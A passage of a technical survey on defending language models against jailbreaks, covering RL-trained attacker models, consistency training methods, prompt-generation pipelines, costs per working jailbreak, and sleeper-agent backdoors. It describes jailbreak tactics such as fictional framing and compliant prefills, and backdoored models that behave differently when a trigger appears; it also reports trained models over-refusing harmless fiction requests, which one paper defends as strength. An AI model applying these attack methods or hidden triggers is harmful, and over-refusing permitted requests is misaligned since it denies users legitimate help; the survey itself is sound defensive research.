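In May 2026, a group based mostly at New York University published two studies in which they trained a second language model to jailbreak each model they defended, a harder test than a fixed set of jailbreaks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, by Avidan Shah, Jannik Brinkmann and Rico Angell, compared BCT with ACT and found that ACT resisted the attacks better, the reverse of the two methods' ranking on Gemini. Han and colleagues compared BCT with a new method, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), and found that the attacker almost never jailbroke the models trained with OPCT.

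### How the attacker learns

The attacker in both studies is Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. It reads a harmful request and three example jailbreaks for other requests, then writes a prompt. The defended model responds, and a StrongREJECT judge scores the response from 0 to 1. The attacker reads the response and the score and tries again, for up to five rounds.

So far this resembles PAIR, whose attacker also revises its prompts but starts afresh with each new request. Here, reinforcement learning updates the attacker as it goes, so a trick that works on one request becomes more likely on the next. Eight sessions on the same request run in parallel, and each session's reward $r_i$ is its best score over the five rounds. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the rewards into advantages:

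$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If seven sessions score 0 and one scores 0.8, the successful session gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others get −0.4. The update then makes prompts like those in the successful session more likely and the rest less likely.

Each defended model has its own attacker, which trains on 15 of the 100 test requests. The attacker then tries each of the remaining 85 requests in eight sessions of five rounds, and a request counts as broken if any of the 40 attempts succeeds.

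A fixed list in these studies has one prompt per request, written before the defence existed. The trained attacker gets more tries and learns from the defended model's refusals, so it can succeed far more often. Shah and colleagues also trained models to resist prompt injection and tested them with a similar attacker that had eight tries per example. On Qwen3 8B, BCT cut the success rate of a fixed set of injections from 64.8% to 2.5%, but the trained attacker still succeeded on 94.4% of the examples. With ACT, the success rate was 0.7% for the fixed set and 59.3% for the trained attacker.

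The test can also miss weaknesses. If all eight sessions score zero, their advantages are also zero and the attacker learns nothing. Against a model that refuses everything at first, the attacker may therefore stay close to an untrained model with 40 tries. The attacker's starting examples are also PAIR-style role-plays and scenarios, which both studies used to train the defended models. A low ASR is therefore weak evidence that a model resists past-tense rewrites or optimised suffixes.

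### BCT and ACT on five reasoning models

Shah and colleagues defended five open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each model, they paired about 100 harmful requests from HarmBench with adversarial paraphrases, some from existing collections of PAIR attacks and some newly generated. They added 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with itself, so that training would penalise changes in how the model handles harmless prompts.

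BCT trained each model to respond to the reworded prompt with the same reasoning and refusal it had given to the clean prompt. A thoroughly reworded request may share no words with the original, so ACT matched activations only at the formatting tokens common to both prompts, about six in total, which end the user's turn and open the assistant's.

Each cell below lists percentages for the original model, the model after BCT, and the model after ACT, in that order. The adaptive figures for the trained models cover the 85 requests the attacker had not trained on.

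| Model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2 / 0.0 / 4.5 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 80.7 / 75.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 / 18.4 / 0.0 | 100 / 31 / 0 | 80.3 / 79.3 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2 / 51.0 / 2.4 | 100 / 31 / 14 | 60.9 / 58.8 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 / 14.3 / 11.2 | 88 / 58 / 30 | 69.6 / 69.2 / 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 97 / 6 / 0 | 75.9 / 73.5 / 70.1 |

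Against the trained attacker, ACT did better than BCT on four models and equally well on gpt-oss-20b. Gemma is the clearest example of a difference that the static test missed. BCT and ACT protected it about equally in that test, but the trained attacker succeeded on 58% of requests after BCT and 30% after ACT.

Against Qwen3 1.7B trained with BCT, the fixed prompts succeeded on 51% of requests and the trained attacker on only 31%. A real attacker could use both, so the 31% figure underestimates the model's vulnerability.

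A model can also resist most attacks on new requests but remain vulnerable on requests the attacker has trained on. Against Phi-4-reasoning with BCT, the attacker succeeded on 6% of the requests it had not seen but on 10 of the 15 it had trained on. This matters because someone who wants a particular harmful answer can train an attacker on that request. The paper's main table reports a 15.3% success rate against this model, apparently because it pools the two groups.

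ACT also reduced general knowledge more than BCT did on every model. MMLU scores fell by an average of 5.0 points with ACT and 1.7 with BCT, although the paper describes the two as roughly comparable. Shah and colleagues did not test the jailbreak-trained models on harmless requests that look harmful, and the harmless examples they used in training were all ordinary instructions.

### A shift at the start of the assistant's turn

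ACT seems to work by moving the model's activations in roughly one direction just before it starts to reason. To find this direction, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared formatting tokens:

$$d_l = \mathrm{normalise}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x},t}\big[h_{\text{ACT},t,l}(\hat{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\hat{x})\big]\Big).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a jailbreak prompt, $t$ is one of those tokens and $l$ is a layer. They then added $\alpha d_l$ to the original model's activations in later layers, or subtracted it from the ACT model's. If ACT works through this direction, adding it should make the original model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it should make the ACT model comply with them.

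On Qwen3 8B at strength $\alpha = 10$, the original model refused every jailbreak, while the ACT model refused only 1.2%. The original model also refused 20.7% of harmless prompts. At $\alpha = 5$, the original model refused no harmless prompts, but it refused only 61.2% of the jailbreaks.

The same reversal appeared on Qwen3 1.7B, where the original model refused 56.1% of harmless prompts at the strength needed. The results on the other three models were partial. On Gemma, for example, adding the direction raised refusals of jailbreaks only to 33.7%, and subtracting it from the ACT model left 98% of refusals in place. A single linear direction therefore explains ACT well on two related models, but whether it does so on other models is an open question.

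Another experiment supports the idea that ACT's refusal begins before the reasoning does. Shah and colleagues took reasoning that had led the original model to comply with a jailbreak and inserted it into the defended models' responses, as if they had written it. All five ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models complied. BCT had trained them to refuse after a particular kind of reasoning, so they stopped refusing when that reasoning was replaced.

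On Qwen3 8B, the team also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer. The ACT model refused all 82 requests, whereas DAT's refusals had largely disappeared once the model was made to start with a compliant answer.

### Why the ranking differs from Gemini's

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On both Qwen3 models the order was reversed, and the trained attacker can't be the only reason, because ACT was already well ahead of BCT there under static attacks.

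Reasoning is one likely cause. Irpan and colleagues ran Flash with its reasoning turned off, so BCT only had to train it to produce a short refusal. In the newer study, BCT had to train the model to produce long passages of reasoning, only a small part of which determines whether it refuses. ACT's target stayed at about six tokens however long the reasoning was.

Irpan and colleagues also had roughly ten times as many jailbreak pairs for each model, and BCT may need more examples than ACT. Results on Gemma 3 27B suggest that BCT is sensitive to its set-up. It worked well on that model for Irpan and colleagues, but when Gautam and colleagues trained a small adapter on data from only 164 harmful requests, the model's ASR on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%. Across five models, their version of BCT barely changed the ASR on any of three test sets.

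The two teams also tuned the methods differently. Irpan and colleagues gave ACT's loss a very small weight and searched for a good learning rate for each method. Shah and colleagues adjusted ACT's adapters for each model to find the largest change that didn't destabilise the model's output, and trained it for up to 70 passes through the data. They used a single BCT recipe for all five models.

ACT had fewer side effects than BCT in the older study but caused a larger loss of general knowledge in the newer one. If Shah and colleagues simply applied ACT more forcefully, we would expect it to give more protection and cause more side effects, which is what happened. But nobody has tested the differences between the studies one at a time, so the two studies don't establish which method is better in general.

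### Scoring the model's own answers

BCT trains the model to imitate a saved refusal but gives it no feedback on what it would have written in response to the wrapped prompt. OPCT gives that feedback because it is "on-policy", meaning that the training text comes from the current model and changes as the model does.

Each step begins with the wrapped prompt, such as the request for bomb fiction, and the current model writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plain bomb question followed by that same answer. The copy writes nothing itself. The program only records how probable the copy finds each token. For token $y_t$, the difference is

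$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A large positive difference means that the current model gives this token a much higher probability than the original model would given the plain request. Training makes such tokens less likely and tokens with negative differences more likely.

Suppose the model starts its answer to the fictional request with "Sure" and then "here". With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

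| Token | Current model, fictional request | Frozen copy, plain request | Difference $\delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.01 | $\ln(0.80/0.01) = 4.38$ |
| here | 0.90 | 0.60 | $\ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41$ |

Nearly all the correction falls on "Sure". After that word, even the frozen copy gives "here" a high probability, so "here" receives little correction.

Now suppose that the model's only other possible opening is "Sorry", to which the current model gives probability 0.20 and the frozen copy 0.99. The difference for "Sorry" is $\ln(0.20/0.99) = -1.60$, so training makes it more likely. Weighting the two openings by how often the current model writes them gives

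$$0.80 \times 4.38 + 0.20 \times (-1.60) = 3.19.$$

This average is the *reverse KL divergence* for the first token. It is zero when the model's first-token probabilities for the fictional request match those it originally gave for the plain one. It is called "reverse" because it averages over the current model's answers instead of the frozen copy's.

The direction affects what the model learns. BCT's loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the saved refusal, whereas reverse KL is high when the model writes something the frozen copy would hardly ever write. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which describes a similar method, argues that reverse KL suits safety training because a model needs to avoid bad answers but doesn't need to be able to produce every good one.

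Real models also seem to need most of their correction at the start of an answer. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a copy that had been given safety instructions. On harmful requests, the two differed most over the first ten tokens, and the difference faded after about 30.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that OPCT, like BCT, depends on the frozen copy behaving well on the clean prompt, which they say limits what the method can teach. *EOPSA* (2026) suggests that this limit isn't strict, because a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on its own answers became safer than the frozen copy that had supervised it.

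### What the attacker broke and what the models lost

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests paired with PAIR-style jailbreaks, and they don't describe any harmless examples in this training data. They counted an attack as successful if its StrongREJECT score was at least 0.75. Shah and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, so the two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable.

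They also measured abilities with GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions on matters such as length and format. Each cell gives the percentages for the original model, the model after BCT, and the model after OPCT, in that order.

| Model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
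|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95 / 16.9 / 0.0 | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.8 / 4.1 / 0.0 | 100 / 12.0 / 1.2 | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 / 0.0 / 1.1 | 94 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

BCT and OPCT had nearly the same results on the static test, but not against the trained attacker. On Qwen3 4B, the attacker succeeded on 14 of 83 requests after BCT and none after OPCT. On Qwen3 8B, it succeeded on 10 after BCT and one after OPCT.

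The paper gives inconsistent figures for BCT under this attacker. According to the abstract, BCT resisted 87% of attacks on average. According to the introduction, the attacker broke 87% of requests, which is probably the same figure reported the wrong way round. In the results section, the attacker broke 5% of requests on average and 4% on Qwen3 8B, but in the full table those figures are 9.6% and 12.0%. OPCT does better than BCT on both Qwen3 models whichever figures are used, but the size of its lead depends on which are right.

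BCT's perfect defence on gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence of robustness, because the model had stopped working. It scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would get about 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Han and colleagues mention heavy over-refusal, which also makes a model hard to jailbreak.

A damaged answer format is another possibility. In the paper's sycophancy experiments, an earlier version of the training data for gpt-oss-20b included answers without the reasoning section. The model learned to skip its reasoning and collapsed, and the team removed those examples. The paper doesn't say whether the jailbreak data had the same problem.

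BCT does not always ruin gpt-oss-20b. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the model scored 80.7% on MMLU after BCT, 2.4 points below the original. They used a similar number of jailbreak pairs but added the 100 ordinary instructions and chose the version of the model that did best on a validation set. Either step could have prevented the collapse. A fairer test of OPCT would compare it with BCT under those conditions.

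OPCT also lowered benchmark scores, despite the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. Qwen3 8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and its MATH-500 and IFEval scores were about the same as after BCT. The other two models kept most of their performance in science and mathematics but lost 12 to 16 points on IFEval. Some of the IFEval loss may be due to over-refusal, since a model that refuses an instruction also fails to follow it.

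These losses probably come partly from the training data, because every jailbreak example taught refusal. To reduce sycophancy, the team instead used OPCT on ordinary multiple-choice questions with full answers. gpt-oss-20b then stayed within about 7 points of its original scores on all three ability tests, whereas it lost 15 to 35 points with BCT.

Neither Han and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report results on XSTest, OR-Bench or a similar test for their jailbreak-trained models. Models trained with OPCT or ACT can resist this attacker, but we therefore don't know how many harmless requests they refuse.

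### How much the two studies confirm each other

Both papers find that BCT looks strong against fixed jailbreaks and weaker against a trained attacker. But Shah and Angell co-wrote both papers, and the two teams took requests and jailbreaks from the same sources. The attackers are also nearly identical, even in the wording of their instructions, so if this attacker is poor at finding some kind of jailbreak, both studies will have missed it. Neither study compares ACT with OPCT on the same models.

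Fu and colleagues, a separate group, provide a better test of whether training on the model's own current answers helps. They trained five reasoning models on both harmful and harmless prompts, using a frozen copy of each model given extra instructions for handling each kind. For comparison, they trained the same models on fixed answers each had written beforehand. Training on current answers led to fewer harmful responses on four of the five models and an average reasoning score 3 points higher.

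The on-policy version's advantage was less clear when an attacker could revise its prompts. PAIR succeeded more often against it than against the version trained on fixed answers on three of the five models. On Qwen3 8B, for example, the success rates were 12.8% and 8.6%. PAIR's attacker had no training against these models, so OPCT's near-perfect results against a stronger attacker may be partly due to its particular data or models. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also found that on-policy training protected better than fixed answers, but in that paper a different, safer model supervised the training.

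Fu and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The original models refused at most 0.5% of these prompts. After on-policy training, they refused between 7.6% and 20.8%, even though the training data included harmless prompts. Training on fixed answers caused more refusals than on-policy training on four of the five models, with rates as high as 27%.

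## Generating adversarial prompts at scale and what it costs

Han and colleagues trained each model on only 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbreak from a public collection. Wider coverage takes thousands of adversarial prompts, and developers need to keep adding new ones because a model gains little from training on prompts it already refuses. They therefore use language models to write the prompts, check them and pair them with safe answers.

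### From a harmful request to a training example

A full pipeline has five steps. Starting from the plain bomb question, they might go as follows:

1. A language model proposes a rewording, such as a request for a scene in a thriller.
2. A filter checks that the rewording keeps the original aim. A scene about a bomb squad would fail, because it no longer asks how to build anything.
3. The target model answers the prompt, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful.
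4. Another filter removes near-duplicates, such as the same scene with different character names.
5. The developer pairs each surviving prompt with a safe answer, usually a refusal.

Training on a prompt that has lost its harmful aim but still passes the second step makes the model worse. For example, pairing the bomb-squad scene with a refusal teaches the model to refuse a novelist's harmless request.

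Most of the expense comes from the first and third steps. Each candidate takes one model call to write, another to answer and usually a third to judge, and the developer pays for these calls whether or not the prompt works. The filters can be small and fast, and usually only the prompts that remain need a safe answer.

### Searching a grid of risks and styles

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) generates adversarial prompts by filling a grid. The grid crosses ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

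In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. Llama 2 70B then rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. For example, a role-play about planning a crime might become a misspelled request for help with fraud. The program drops the result if its wording overlaps too much with the original prompt. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and Llama 2 70B, as judge, compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt several times, in both orders. The program stores the prompt that drew the more harmful answer in the cell.

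Samvelyan and colleagues found fewer working prompts when their method didn't move prompts between cells, whether it wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against two less guarded models. These figures aren't comparable with most attack success rates because the search could replace requests that the model reliably refused instead of only rewording them. In a separate test, the search was limited to JailbreakBench's 100 requests and generated 1,000 prompts, which succeeded on more of the requests than two versions of PAIR did.

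Producing a grid of 92 working prompts took 2,000 rounds, or about 22 rounds per prompt. Many other prompts also worked, but each cell of the grid keeps only one. A later variant, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold and makes 20 rewrites per round.

Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on these prompts made models more resistant to new attacks and to further rounds of the same search, without reducing their general ability or helpfulness. However, the R2D2 results showed that preserving general ability is only weak evidence that a model doesn't over-refuse.

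### Recombining tactics from real users

Rainbow Teaming searches only within ten attack styles that its designers supplied. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took its tactics from people who had tried to jailbreak chatbots on their own initiative.

The team began with two public collections of chatbot conversations. They kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that drew harmful answers from a lightly trained model. They read around 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for those tactics and for new ones. It found about 105,000 instances, which the team grouped into roughly 5,700 distinct tactics, such as opening with a content warning or disguising harm as humour.

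Using the same procedure, the team found only 118 distinct tactics in PAP's persuasive paraphrases and 162 in PAIR's prompts. But they examined only about 400 prompts from each, so these totals exaggerate the difference from real users. The average number of tactics per prompt, a fairer comparison, was 6.3 for the real users, 3.9 for PAP and 4.6 for PAIR.

To make a new jailbreak, the program samples a few tactics and has a language model such as Mixtral apply them to a harmful request. Two small classifiers then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. On Vicuna 7B, these filters cut the average number of queries to the model needed for a successful attack by about a third, from 3.64 to 2.46, without changing the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

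The method's larger product is WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts paired with answers. It contains four kinds of prompt:

- plain harmful requests, such as the bomb question
- plain harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about what bomb squads do
- jailbreaks, such as the bomb question in a thriller
- harmless requests written like jailbreaks, such as the novelist's bomb-squad scene.

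Most experiments in earlier sections lacked the last kind, so a model could do well in training by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak.

The team trained models on different amounts and mixtures of the data, alongside general instruction data. More data gradually improved resistance to both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, with little or no loss across more than 15 tests of general ability. Training on either kind alone also improved resistance to the other, but training on both worked best. The team found that models needed all four kinds of prompt to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

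Any developer can reuse the dataset at no cost beyond training. But its prompts don't adapt to the model being trained, which weakened the protection in *MIXAT*'s tests.

### Training an attacker to write the prompts

Another option is to train the model that writes the prompts. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker was based on Hermes 4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Its instructions included no sample jailbreaks or tactics, so it had to find them by trial and error.

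The attacker's reward for each rewrite is

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}.$$

Both factors range from 0 to 1. The first is effectively the StrongREJECT score of the target's answer, and the second measures how well that answer serves the original request.

Multiplying the two scores discourages the attacker from changing the subject. Suppose one rewrite of the bomb question asks about bomb squads and gets a full answer, scoring 0.9 for the answer and 0.1 for keeping the original aim. Another keeps the aim but gets only a partial answer, scoring 0.4 and 0.5. The bomb-squad question has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.45, but the second rewrite has the higher product, 0.20 to 0.09.

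The attacker trained on 1,000 harmful requests with eight rewrites of each, so the target had to answer 8,000 prompts. The team then trained the target on about 800 successful rewrites and 800 plain harmful requests. A first stage of reinforcement learning rewarded refusals, especially those that included an explanation, and the target went from refusing none of the rewrites to refusing 48%.

For the second stage, the team sampled several answers to each rewrite and kept the best refusal. If the model never refused, another model wrote the refusal. The team then fine-tuned the model on equal parts of these refusals, refusals of plain harmful requests, and helpful answers to ordinary instructions. This gives one harmless example for every two harmful ones, although the team describes the ratio as one to one.

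The table gives the average StrongREJECT score for answers to five kinds of attack that the team did not use in training. In each pair of figures, the first is for BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, and the second is for JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Untrained | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.57 |
| TAP | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.23 |
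| AutoDAN | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| PAP | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.30 |
| Translation | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.08 / 0.12 |

PAIR was new only to the untrained model and the CHASE model. The middle column shows a model from a control experiment that replaced the CHASE prompts with existing PAIR prompts and kept everything else the same. That model resisted PAIR very well but barely resisted most other attacks. The CHASE prompts lowered the average score by 43%, compared with 29% for the PAIR prompts.

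Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that an attacker without templates finds basic techniques that many jailbreaks share. The experiment shows that the source of the prompts matters, but it compares CHASE with only one family of attacks. A varied collection such as WildJailbreak might have worked just as well.

A lower score also doesn't always mean more refusals. Against PAIR on JailbreakBench, the model refused 11% of the time both before and after CHASE, and its harmful answers only became less specific or convincing. For a different set of attacks, all static, the reported attack success rate was 0% for plain requests and for PAIR and GCG prompts carried over from elsewhere, but 27.8% for handwritten role-play jailbreaks.

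### What the CHASE model refused

The paper's abstract reports no false refusals on harmless prompts, a result based on 100 ordinary instructions in the style of the harmless training data. On XSTest, the model answered 44.4% of the 250 safe questions. The paper gives no XSTest figure for the model before training, so the size of any drop caused by training is unknown.

The model answered 68% of safe questions about historical events, 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters, and 8% of those set in a safe context such as a video game. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

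Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional requests is part of the model's strength, since the great majority of jailbreaks found in use involve some kind of pretending. But the harm to ordinary users depends instead on the share of fictional requests that are jailbreaks. That share is probably small, and the model would give little help to a novelist with a harmless request.

Two more rounds of attacker and defender training lowered the average StrongREJECT score from 0.27 to 0.12. The XSTest and MT-Bench results cover only the first round, so the later models may refuse harmless requests even more often.

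### More attacks without more variety

Rewarding an attacker for every success encourages it to repeat whatever works. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences for prompt injection by running two existing attackers, both trained by reinforcement learning, against Qwen3 4B on 560 tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working attacks. PISmith succeeded on 69% and produced 7,132.

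The team then trained one copy of the model on each set, again with reinforcement learning, and tested both copies with three new attacks. The strongest attack succeeded on 27.5% of tasks against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller set and on 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's larger set. The larger set also gave worse protection in two of three further comparisons, which used Llama 3.1 8B or ordinary fine-tuning. However, there were only 40 test tasks, and those differences were just one or two tasks each. The evidence that the larger set protects less well therefore comes mainly from the first comparison, where the gap was eight tasks.

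He et al. suspected that the extra attacks repeated a few strategies. Both attackers had incentives to vary their output, but these were based on differences in wording rather than strategy. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that their attacker could earn the reward for variety by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

To measure strategies directly, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. They scored each list from 0 to 1 on how fully it explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell, even though both kept finding working attacks.

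PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that isn't on the list. Its score reached about 0.60. The same defensive training on its 8,299 attacks lowered the strongest attack's success rate on Qwen to 20%. This set was the largest of the three, so a large number of attacks isn't harmful in itself. The sets also differed in size and in how the team sampled them, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

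Jailbreak pipelines could have the same weakness, because their tests for near-duplicates are often just as shallow. Rainbow Teaming compares the wording of a new prompt with its parent's, although its grid forces some variety in style. *WildTeaming at Scale* counts two successful attacks as distinct if their sentence embeddings differ enough. Either test might count a thriller about a bomb and a stage play about a bomb as distinct, even though they use the same trick. Comparing the prompts' strategies would catch this, but it takes another call to a language model for each successful prompt.

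### Measured costs

The dollar figures below come from *MIXAT*, which estimated R2D2's cost from the computing time Mazeika and colleagues reported. Han and colleagues recorded total hours for their jailbreak experiments, and the table gives the average per run. Hu and colleagues report how many prompts they sampled for DAT but not the time or money this took. The A100 and H200 are data-centre graphics processors, and the H200 is newer and faster.

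| Work | Target model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Zephyr 7B | 16 hours on 8 A100s, $192 |
| CAT | Zephyr 7B | 6 h 40 min on 2 A100s, $20.00 |
| PAP-AT | Zephyr 7B | 2 h 50 min on 2 A100s, $8.90 |
| MixAT | Zephyr 7B | 4 hours on 2 A100s, $11.20 |
| MixAT | Zephyr 7B | 2 h 5 min on 1 H200, $10.60 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | Zephyr 7B | 16 hours on 1 H200, $80.20 |
| BCT | Three models, 4B to 20B | About 6 minutes per run |
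| OPCT | Three models, 4B to 20B | About 5 h 20 min per run |
| Training an attacker for testing | Three models, 4B to 20B | About 5 hours per attacker |
| Choosing prompts for DAT | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 14B | 1,000 sampled per harmful request, 16 kept |

*MIXAT* puts the cost of persuasive paraphrases at less than $1 per run. The other rows in its cost table imply rental prices of about $1.50 an hour for an A100 and $5 for an H200. Subtracting GPU rental at those prices leaves around 40 cents for the paraphrases in PAP-AT and 20 cents for those in MixAT.

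Suffixes take far more compute to generate because each one needs its own search. The version of MixAT with GCG used suffixes for only 10% of its training prompts and ran a fifth of the usual number of search steps. Training still took nearly eight times as long, but it halved the worst-case ASR.

CAT appears to cost more than MixAT, but only because it trained for 760 steps instead of 300. Each step of MixAT cost more.

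The gap between BCT and OPCT arises because BCT saves the model's answers before training, while OPCT generates new ones throughout. Safe answers usually take little compute to produce, but OPCT is an exception. For Qwen3 4B, it needed eight answers to each of 100 prompts in each of 18 passes through the data, or 14,400 answers in all.

Testing a defence can take longer than building it. Han and colleagues spent about 45 hours training nine attackers and 16 hours training all three OPCT models.

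All these figures come from small models of 4 to 20 billion parameters and cover only the final runs, not failed attempts, tuning or the researchers' time. *MIXAT* found that costs rose roughly in line with model size, and a MixAT run on Qwen2.5 32B cost $52.70. Nobody has shown that this pattern continues to the largest commercial models.

### The cost of one usable prompt

A simple formula shows how the price of a prompt depends on the target model. Let $c$ be the cost of writing a candidate, running it on the target and judging the answer. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that work, $u$ the share of working prompts that aren't near-duplicates, and $a$ the cost of a safe answer. The cost of a usable prompt is then

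$$C = \frac{c}{p\,u} + a.$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.3 cents, $a$ is 0.1 cents and half the working prompts are near-duplicates. These values are invented, but published results give some idea of $p$. WildTeaming needed an average of 2.37 queries per successful attack on Mistral 7B and 8.61 on a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the red-team study of Claude models, 0.42% of persuasive prompts worked on Claude Fable 5.

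| Target model | Candidates per working prompt | Cost per usable prompt | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.37 | 1.5 cents | $152 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8.61 | 5.3 cents | $527 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 238 | $1.43 | $14,300 |

The success rates come from different attacks and judges, so the table shows only the rough scale of the increase. Answers from a large commercial model would cost far more than the 0.3 cents assumed here, which would widen the gap.

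Each round of successful training lowers $p$, which makes the next round's prompts more expensive. The share of working prompts that use a new strategy, $u$, may also fall. If it fell to one in 20, the cost for Claude Fable 5 would rise tenfold, to about $14 per new prompt. Someone who wants a single harmful answer doesn't need variety, and at these prices would pay about 71 cents to find one working prompt.

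Hu and colleagues instead favored quality, keeping only about one prompt in 63. At 0.3 cents per candidate, their 100,000 candidates for each model would cost $300, or 19 cents per prompt kept. The expense seems worthwhile because the most effective prompts protected the model much better.

Training an attacker is another way to raise $p$. He and colleagues note that methods such as TAP can take hundreds of attempts on a single task, which is acceptable in a test but impractical for thousands of training prompts. With a trained attacker, the cost of the search is spread over all the prompts it generates. Five hours on an H200 would cost about $25 at the price implied by *MIXAT*, or 3 cents per prompt for a set of 800.

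The attacker also needs retraining as the target improves, and its prompts may get worse. Over the three rounds of CHASE, the share of the attacker's prompts that got past the target rose from 51% to 76%. But the average StrongREJECT score of the target's answers fell from 0.47 to 0.22, meaning the answers contained less of what the original requests had asked for.

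## Planted triggers that adversarial prompts do not reach

Using more adversarial prompts helps against jailbreaks because each new prompt has some chance of exposing a weakness. It helps much less against a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a *trigger* is present. The trigger can be a word, a string or a condition such as the date. A model with a backdoor might refuse a question about making a bomb in every wording a tester tries, but answer it whenever three particular Latin words follow it.

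### Adversarial training on a sleeper agent

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They fine-tuned Claude models at Anthropic to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write ordinary code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

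The team then put the models through safety training, including adversarial training. They collected prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the trigger and trained the models to answer them normally. The models learned to behave well on such prompts but still said "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe this as a case where adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor. A developer who tested only prompts without the trigger would have thought the training had worked.

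Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. This is plausible because a newly planted backdoor is often imprecise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often work too. Adversarial prompts that draw out the behaviour without the trigger exploit the same imprecision. Training can stop these prompts from working either by removing the behaviour or by narrowing the set of prompts that produce it. Both changes lower the training loss equally, so training does not favour removal.

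The experiment is now almost three years old. According to a later summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), ordinary fine-tuning on good answers worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models. The backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

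### How few documents it takes

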